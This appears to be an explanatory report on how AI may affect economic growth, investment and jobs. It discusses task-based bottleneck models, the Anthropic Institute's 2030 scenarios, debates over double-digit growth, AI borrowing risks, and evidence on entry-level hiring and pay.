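Y = [½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5 this simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If AI multiplies A by 10 and B stays at 1, total output rises to 1.82. If AI multiplies A by 100, output rises to 1.98. Even with unlimited A, output only doubles. The tasks that AI transformed also become so cheap that their share of spending falls from a half to about 1 per cent by the time A reaches 100.

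The doubling assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone who did the automated half moved to the other half and worked equally well there, B would double and total output would quadruple. In general, when AI can do all but a share u of the tasks at no cost, output can rise to 1/u times its old level if nobody changes jobs, or 1/u² times if all the workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones.

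The limit on output therefore rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. If workers do not move, output can rise tenfold when 10 per cent of tasks are left and a hundredfold when 1 per cent are left. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first few. Once no tasks are left, labour no longer limits output, although energy, land and raw materials still might.

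The limit also disappears if tasks substitute easily for each other, because customers who could not get bricks laid would instead buy something that AI makes in abundance. With σ at 2, multiplying A by 100 raises output about thirtyfold.

Economists don't know σ well. Their estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and there is a ceiling only if σ is below 1. The figure of 0.5 traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and people may substitute between tasks differently once AI has changed what those tasks involve.

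### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) combines the task formula, bottlenecks and a job market in a single model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and the economists used Anthropic's Claude as a research assistant. Anthropic sells AI, so it gains if customers and investors expect a lot from the technology. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's. The equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change the inputs in an online tool from Anthropic.

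In the model, either labour or capital does each task, and σ is 0.5. Workers belong to one of two groups. AI affects only the cognitive group, the 62 per cent of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other group includes builders, drivers and carers. When AI takes over a cognitive task, the people who did it have to look for other work, often in an unfamiliar occupation.

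A scenario consists mainly of assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it helps, how often it works alone, and how many new tasks it creates for people. All three scenarios begin with the same mid-2026 estimates for the first two, but they differ on the other three from the start.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
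| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of uses in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
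| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy in the model grows by 2 per cent a year, labour gets 60 per cent of income and unemployment is 3.8 per cent.

The authors write that "the scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". According to Fortune, Anthropic doesn't say which scenario it thinks is more likely either. When Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects public opinion and doesn't make that scenario more likely.

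The TFP gain in the substantial scenario is not unusual. It averages about 0.5 percentage points a year over six years, less than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. GDP growth reaches 5.4 per cent because most of the gain comes near the end of the period and firms add a lot of capital.

The extra capital required is the least convincing part of the larger scenarios. In the model, the country's capital is worth about three and a half years of output. The extreme scenario needs 56 per cent more by 2030, so Americans would have to build extra capital worth about two years of output in three and a half years. They now invest roughly a fifth of their output each year, and much of that replaces worn-out capital. Even the substantial scenario needs extra capital worth nearly half a year's output. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, and foreigners could lend some of the money. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge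 that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They justify this by noting that companies can build data centres in a year or two and raise money for them worldwide. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32.4 to 21.3 per cent.

Labour's share falls because the entire wage bill of an automated task goes to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Bottlenecks tend to raise labour's share, because people spend more of their income on the tasks that still need workers. In the extreme scenario, labour receives a smaller share of a larger economy, so total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain.

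The unemployment figures depend partly on assumptions unrelated to how capable AI is. In the extreme scenario, AI also creates no new tasks for people, and displaced workers find it about four times as hard to switch occupations as they do now. Unemployment would be lower if AI were equally powerful but changing jobs were easier.

The model leaves out several things that could raise or lower growth. It has no robots, so AI never affects physical work. It also has no recessions or financial crises, although a fall in AI spending could cause one.

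### Whether growth could reach double digits

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that AI's capabilities are exploding, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline. This is optimistic for economists, since those surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only about 3.5 per cent even if AI progress was rapid.

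The cumulative effect of a growth rate is hard to judge, so Moll and Imas suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years and working backwards to the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows tenfold in 15 years grows by 16.6 per cent a year, and at that rate it is a hundred times as large after 30 years.

Moll has bet $40,000 against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins unless American GDP per person rises by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a recovery from a slump doesn't count. The other side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, put up $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, they come out ahead on average if the probability of such growth is above 20 per cent, so they can take the bet and still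 think they will probably lose. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), so his employer might prefer a less sceptical view.

Predictions of double-digit growth are common among people who build AI, Moll and Imas note, citing Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Amodei has mentioned 10 to 15 per cent. Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Elon Musk predicted in December 2025 that double-digit growth was 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years* (2025). By September 2026, his guess for the next year was 4 per cent, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

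The theory behind such predictions is respectable. Today, a country that doubles its machines without adding workers gets much less than double the output. If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear. Let b be the value a machine produces each year as a fraction of its cost, s the share of output that people invest, and δ the share of machines that wears out each year. The economy then grows at the rate

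g = s × b − δ

If people invest a quarter of output and a tenth of machines wear out each year, growth depends on how long a machine takes to produce output worth its own cost. If it takes one year, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. If it takes two, growth is only 2.5 per cent. Plausible-looking numbers can therefore give either explosive or ordinary growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that a larger AI workforce would produce more ideas, which everybody can use at once. Doubling both machines and ideas could more than double output, so growth would keep accelerating. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled out growth ten times as fast as today's. They call such growth plausible if AI can do most human work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the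 result depends heavily on the returns to scale assumed for production without human labour, which nobody has been able to observe.

Moll and Imas accept the theory. They argue that double-digit growth would require five conditions to hold together, and that they probably won't.

**Fast automation across the whole economy.** The optimists have a strong argument that growth can be very fast without AI doing everything. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth could exceed 20 per cent when AI had automated only 30 per cent of tasks, a result that surprised Epoch's own researchers. Under the bottleneck formula, if AI makes 30 per cent of tasks free and all the workers move to the rest, output roughly doubles. Doubling over 3 years means growth of 26 per cent a year, while doubling over 15 years means 4.7 per cent, which Moll and Imas find reasonable.

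The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent, and the evidence on speed mostly favours Moll and Imas. People use AI for very little of the work it could do, and robots still can't load a dishwasher. Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer ones, which shows that a society can build and reorganise at that pace. But those countries were copying methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas firms adopting AI have to discover their own.

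**Continued high spending on what AI produces.** A sector adds to growth in proportion to its share of spending. If output in the automated sector grows by 50 per cent a year but people spend only a tenth of their money there, the sector adds 5 percentage points to growth. When σ is below 1, the sector's share of spending shrinks as its prices fall. Imas suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people will increasingly spend on services in which the presence of a human is part of the value, such as care or live performance. By definition, AI can't automate those services however much it improves, but nobody knows what share of their income people would spend on them. Filippucci and colleagues include this kind of effect in their estimates and don't find it a large obstacle at the gains they expect over the next decade. It would be much stronger at the gains the optimists expect.

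**Growth depends on buyers for the output and firms willing to invest.** If the gains go almost entirely to the owners of capital, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, ordinary workers won't have much more to spend. Growth could still continue if owners spend the money on more data centres and factories, but they will do so only if they expect someone eventually to buy what those produce.

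The condition that no cyber incidents destroy economic value is stricter than it needs to be. An economy that would otherwise grow by 15 per cent could lose 3 per cent of its output to AI-driven attacks every year and still grow by more than 10 per cent. Attacks would push growth below 10 per cent only if they were frequent and enormous, or frightened firms into disconnecting their AI systems.

**AI might cause explosive technological progress by automating research.** METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic gives this some support. But research outside software often has slow physical steps. *Interesting shallow round up* describes a scientist who has to summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes. A model that summarised every paper instantly would not speed up the pipetting.

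In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, partly because of the model's assumptions. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so a 5 per cent gain in GDP can raise a 1 per cent rate of progress to at most 1.05 per cent. The model also assumes that new ideas never improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues say their figure is probably a lower bound. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Philip Trammell complains that the debate has relied too much on models of this kind, in which only a lack of research effort holds technology back.

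The extreme scenario also shows that Moll and Imas are too strict in requiring all five conditions to hold. In that scenario, the economy grows by 15 per cent in a year with no robots and hardly any extra technological progress from research, because AI automates nearly half of cognitive work in a few years. Growth that fast can't last unless AI goes on to take over physical work or speed up research, so one or two years of double-digit growth are more plausible than a decade of it. Average growth of 4 to 5 per cent over the next 10 to 15 years is better supported than anything above 10 per cent, and is already near the top of the range of mainstream estimates.

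### Building data centres and using them

AI has already affected GDP, but mostly because companies are building it. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October 2026 that AI spending was keeping global growth near 3 per cent (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Asian hardware makers were gaining the most.

A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, whether or not anyone later uses it for something worthwhile. The effect on growth depends on whether spending is rising. If companies spend 1 per cent of GDP on data centres one year and 2 per cent the next, the increase adds at most one percentage point to growth. If they spend 2 per cent again in the third year, construction is just as busy but contributes roughly nothing to growth. If they cut back instead, the contribution turns negative. Imports reduce the contribution to domestic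 GDP. When an American company buys chips made in Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise, and the extra output counts towards Taiwan's GDP.

By contrast, a firm that learns to do the same work in fewer hours keeps that productivity gain every year without further spending. Forecasts of higher growth in the 2030s depend on such gains, which are much harder to find in the data.

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, against an expected 2.1, according to Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026). On the day that figure came out, the investor Cathie Wood predicted double-digit growth because AI models were processing 25 times as many tokens as a year before. But the price per token had fallen by 90 per cent or more. If it fell by 90 per cent, spending on tokens rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, and if it fell by 99 per cent, spending dropped by three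 quarters. Processing more tokens also does not necessarily raise GDP, because GDP counts the value that people add, and output that nobody uses, such as unread email drafts, adds none.

British figures are more encouraging, but AI's effect on them is no clearer. In *AI and growth*, Allas (2026) found that business investment grew by 3.7 per cent a year in the two years to mid-2026, compared with 0.5 per cent in the two years before. Total investment was still only 18.8 per cent of GDP, almost the same as before the pandemic. The official data suggest AI may have played a part but don't confirm it. The Straits Times' *AI may be starting to show up in the productivity data* points to strong growth in output per hour in both Britain and the United States. But output per hour can rise just because each worker has more equipment, so it isn't good evidence of a gain in total factor productivity.

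### Why productivity lags behind adoption

The third AI100 panel found that AI's gains aren't yet visible in national statistics, but this doesn't rule out large gains later. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 per cent of tasks, people use it for a tenth of those, and each use raises productivity by 35 to 57 per cent. With labour getting 60 per cent of income, the task formula gives a total TFP gain since 2024 of only about 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, and statisticians often revise a single year's growth by that much. The modest and extreme scenarios are nearly identical up to this point and diverge mainly after 2027, so nobody can tell from today's weak figures which path the economy is on.

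Firms also have to put in work before they gain from AI. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI, and its output falls by about 5 per cent. The new procedures are an investment, but national accounts mostly don't record them as one, so the firm looks less productive. If the procedures later raise output by 4 per cent, the firm needs another 15 months to make up what it lost. Economists call this dip and recovery a productivity J-curve, and BNP Paribas expects AI to follow it. Factory owners went through something similar when they adopted electric motors.

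The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that will never raise productivity, because in its early years such a technology looks the same as one that raises productivity late. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead of similar firms that didn't, well before the national figures improve.

Some of the gains from AI may never appear in GDP. If a free chatbot helps someone fill in a tax form they would have struggled with, they are better off but GDP doesn't change. If they would otherwise have paid an accountant, GDP may even fall. Moll and Imas accept that GDP could leave out part of AI's benefit, so growth of 4 to 5 per cent might accompany a larger improvement in people's lives than that figure suggests.

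### Paying for the boom

Companies are spending on AI now in the hope of productivity gains that may be years away. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) describes a trillion-dollar bet that could become the largest misallocation of capital in history. It covers work by Wachter and Wachter, who asked what future growth would be consistent with such spending. In their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. The low end lies between the Anthropic Institute's modest and substantial scenarios, so the spending could make sense without explosive growth. But the calculation only shows what investors would need to believe about growth, and those beliefs may be wrong.

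Companies are borrowing more of the money they invest in AI. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is only about 1 per cent of America's annual output, and these companies are among the most profitable in the world. The Bank was more concerned about the structure of the financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, a chipmaker may invest in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products. Both companies look healthy as long as the money keeps moving, but trouble at one also hurts the other. The Bank also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures, despite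 recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect.

The debt may grow much larger. Huxiu cites a forecast by the bank JPMorgan that AI-related debt financing will reach $4.1 trillion by 2030. It also argues that AI projects may draw money away from other businesses and raise their borrowing costs. In that case, GDP figures would include the data centres but would not show the factories and shops that other businesses could no longer afford to build.

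AI could disappoint investors and still raise productivity. Prices for AI services are falling quickly, so most of the benefit may go to the firms that use them, and the companies that built the data centres may never earn back their costs. A collapse in AI investment would first remove the support that the IMF describes, and growth would probably fall even if AI kept improving. During the internet boom, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and much of it sat unused for years before traffic caught up. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a data centre left idle that long will be worth much less.

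## How wider use of AI affects jobs and pay

If AI benefits the firms that buy it, they will get more output from each hour of work. They may then employ fewer people, the same number or more. AI takes over some tasks, which reduces the hours a firm needs, but it also makes the firm's output cheaper, so customers may buy more. Workers move to the tasks AI can't do, and new tasks appear, such as checking what AI has written. Economists broadly agree that all these effects occur but disagree about how large each will be.

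### When a team becomes 25 per cent more productive

Suppose a company sells customer support to other businesses and employs 100 people to answer enquiries. AI lets each of them handle 25 per cent more. If the number of enquiries stays the same, the company needs only 80 people. But each enquiry now costs 20 per cent less to answer. If the company cuts its price, clients may buy more support, for instance by adding a phone line where they used to offer only email.

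The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its staff will number

L = 100 × 1.25^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 89 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 112 |
| 2 | 125 |

Real companies also pay for offices and software. If wages are half of the cost, the price falls by 10 per cent instead of 20, and the elasticity of demand would have to be above 2.1 for the company to avoid losing jobs.

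The elasticity of demand differs between kinds of work. People wouldn't want many more password resets if they became cheaper, but many firms have a long list of programs they would commission if programmers cost less. Executives seem to expect a result like the one in the second row of the table. In a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, which Stanford HAI summarises, they predicted that over three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by only 0.8 per cent, so employment would fall by 0.7 per cent.

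A Danish survey provides evidence on the other two channels. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accountants, journalists and software developers. Of those who used chatbots, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. About 8 per cent had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, rising to 17 per cent where employers promoted their use. These tasks included reviewing AI's output and writing rules for its use. New tasks don't necessarily create new jobs, however, since someone who now edits drafts instead of writing them may work the same hours.

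### When a company stops checking

The support example assumes that AI helps people work faster. If AI instead writes the answers and people check them, employment depends on how reliable the AI is.

Suppose a person takes ten minutes to answer an enquiry and three minutes to check an answer from AI, and has to start again if the answer is wrong. If AI is right with probability p, each enquiry takes

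3 + 10(1 − p) minutes

With the same number of enquiries as before, the team of 100 shrinks to 50 when AI is right 80 per cent of the time, to 35 at 95 per cent and to 31 at 99 per cent. By then almost all the remaining work is checking, so further gains in accuracy barely shrink the team. But if the company decides 99 per cent is accurate enough to send answers out unchecked, it needs only one person, to redo the answers that customers complain about.

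A company can afford to stop checking when

(1 − p) × D < K

where K is the cost of a check and D is the extra damage when a mistake reaches a customer. If a check costs $2 and a mistake does $100 of damage, the company should stop at 98 per cent accuracy. If a mistake does $10,000 of damage, it should go on checking until AI is right 99.98 per cent of the time.

Employment could therefore hold up for years while AI improves and then drop suddenly, with little warning in the job statistics. The national fall would probably be more gradual, because companies would reach the threshold at different times. A company can also stop checking some of the work and keep checking the rest. In one study cited by Stanford HAI, accountants used the AI's own confidence scores to decide what to check, and they supported 55 per cent more clients a week. This works only when the scores are informative, and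 they often aren't on open-ended tasks.

Many jobs also combine tasks that depend on one another. In an O-ring job, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. Anthropic, citing work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, says AI might affect employment in such jobs only once it has some part in every task.

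Most occupations are still some way from that point. Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic found that people were using Claude at work for only 33 per cent. Anthropic suggests several reasons for such gaps, including the need for human checks. For example, researchers had rated authorising prescription refills as a task that a language model could speed up, but Anthropic never saw Claude do it.

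### What workplace studies found

Studies of AI at work mostly find gains, but they vary widely. Stanford HAI's collection includes:

| Work | Change with AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 14–15% more issues resolved per hour | Less experienced staff |
| Software development | 26% more completed changes to code | Junior staff |
| Making advertisements | 50% more output per worker | Teams that paired people with AI |
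| Learning a new programming library | No significant change in speed | People who asked AI about concepts |
| Experienced developers on open-source projects | 19% slower | Nobody |

The support company introduced its AI assistant in stages, so researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who didn't yet. In the software study, employers gave developers access at random. These designs allow us to be fairly confident that AI caused the gains. They don't show how much the extra output was worth, since a developer can complete more changes by making smaller ones.

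In METR's study, which found that AI slowed developers down, the developers worked on code they already knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They thought AI had helped them. METR later tried to repeat the experiment but couldn't do so properly, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. If the people who benefit most refuse to take part, such a study will underestimate AI's benefits. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, so the 19 per cent slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The study is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

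Productivity gains are smaller for whole firms than for individual tasks, because people spend much of the day on work AI doesn't help with. A study of 12,000 European firms found that AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent without reducing employment in the short run.

In customer support, the least experienced staff improved by 30 to 35 per cent with AI. A company that can get beginner-level work directly from AI may not need to hire beginners at all, even though AI makes up for much of what they lack.

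### The gap among young American workers

The best-known evidence that this is happening is the Stanford estimate of a 19 per cent shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of American firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in theory speed up.

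From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This is a shortfall of 19 per cent relative to the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss them at a higher rate. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and young workers' employment showed no such decline where people mostly work with AI on a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge from experience.

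A 19 per cent shortfall in this group is hard to see in total employment. Young workers in the two most exposed groups held only about 4 per cent of the jobs in the sample, so the shortfall equals a little under 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early signs and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap remained when they left out technology firms or allowed for interest rates and remote work, but it shrank to 9 points when they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. It's hard to know which figure is better. The smaller one is closer to the truth if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces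 what graduates learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by November 2022 they were roughly back to their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they kept falling for more than three years.

Nearly half of the gap between more and less exposed jobs comes from growth in the less exposed ones, such as home health care, which may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI.

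### Why other studies find less

Anthropic's study, published in March 2026, mainly measured unemployment, using a government household survey. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen systematically more in the most exposed occupations than in those where people hardly used Claude. The method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant.

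Hiring can slow while unemployment stays steady. A graduate who doesn't get a programming job may take another job or go back to university, and the survey doesn't count them as unemployed in either case. Someone who has never worked also has no previous occupation for researchers to classify as exposed to AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, dealt with part of this problem by also counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This added almost two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but they still found no significant increase in summer 2026. However, they compared that summer with the previous four, so any harm AI had already done by then would be part of their baseline.

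The most direct comparison comes from the Danish study, in which Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024 and compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use them. Users earned more, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Any average effect of chatbots on earnings or hours was smaller than 2 per cent, even among people who used them every day.

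Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. The share of early-career workers had dropped by about 0.6 percentage points overall. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workplaces that promoted chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that drop.

This Danish evidence is the strongest against blaming AI, but it has two weaknesses. First, the records end before agents could do long tasks and before much of the American decline. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* notes that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the American decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part. Second, the Danish comparison group also used AI, as about 40 per cent of workers had tried chatbots on the job even at workplaces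 that did nothing to promote them. And if firms everywhere hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, comparing firms would not reveal it.

Results from other countries are just as mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent between mid-2022 and early 2026, while total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8 per cent, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU. It used a wider age band, 15 to 29, and grouped occupations by how much their workers actually use AI, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The wider band can hide a fall among new graduates.

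The Canadian results are harder to reconcile with the American ones. Statistics Canada found that the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI might replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Young Canadians were having trouble finding work of every kind, which suggests that the decline in hiring was mostly due to something other than AI.

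The ADP sample may also exaggerate the American gap. It contains few small firms and no new ones, so it leaves out any young people who found work at start-ups. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 percentage points in ADP's data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was similar in both, at 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey.

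AI is probably one cause of the decline in young people's office jobs in the United States, especially since 2024, but it probably doesn't explain the whole 19 per cent. The best evidence for AI's role is that the losses are largest where people hand it whole tasks, a pattern that interest rates and remote work would not explain. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep widening as agents improve, and later Danish records should begin to show a difference between firms that use AI heavily and firms that don't.

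A fall in entry-level hiring could also leave fewer experienced workers later. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, which did the German study, warned that Europe could end up with unemployment and a shortage of skilled staff at the same time. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since early 2025, according to IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究*, although Anthropic says its heavy use of AI makes it unusual. The shortage will matter only if companies still need experienced people by the time today's graduates would have gained that experience.

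### Who gains

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though their data leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs. One explanation is that employers rarely cut salaries. Another is that AI pushes pay in both directions. In customer support, for example, if AI answers the easy enquiries, the remaining staff need more expertise and can ask for more money, but if it answers the hard ones, almost anyone can do the rest and pay falls.

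Some people have used AI to move into better-paid work. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, and the earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. People often change occupation for better pay, so AI doesn't explain all of this difference. But the link was strongest in IT support and office work, which newcomers can enter without a licence, and absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of study.

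About one job advertisement in ten in advanced economies, and one in twenty in emerging markets, asks for at least one new skill, meaning one that employers have only recently begun to ask for, whether or not it involves AI, according to the IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026). Advertisements that ask for one new skill offer about 3 per cent more pay. Those that ask for four or more offer 15 per cent more in Britain and 8.5 per cent more in the United States, according to EdTech Türkiye's *IMF's Critical Alert*. Learning four new skills may not raise a worker's pay by that much, because employers who ask for so many may be offering better jobs in the first place.

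*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026) found that highly skilled workers benefit directly from this demand. Low-skilled workers also benefit, because better-paid people spend more on services such as restaurants and cleaning. Middle-skilled workers, including many in routine office jobs, lose out.

AI skills bring higher pay to the people who have them but, unlike other new skills, no growth in jobs overall. In regions with high demand for AI skills, employment in occupations vulnerable to AI was 3.6 per cent lower after five years than in regions with less demand, according to the IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026). The paper was published in January 2026, so the five-year effect must have begun before ChatGPT was released and may be weak evidence about the effects of language models.

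Women may lose more from AI than men at the start of their careers. In the ADP sample, 44 per cent of women work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 32 per cent of men. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in those occupations has fallen by 4.5 per cent a year for women aged 22 to 25 and 2.5 per cent a year for men of the same age. Most of the AI-related difference between men and women comes from the occupations they work in.

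Location also matters. Among young Americans in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 21 per cent in the West but only 7 per cent in the South. The IMF (2026) finds that employers in Sweden and the Netherlands can't find enough people with the new skills they want, and it recommends more education and retraining there. Other countries have trained the people but lack firms that can use them. The IMF advises those countries to support innovation and make it easier for firms to borrow, since more training alone would leave graduates with skills that no local employer needs.
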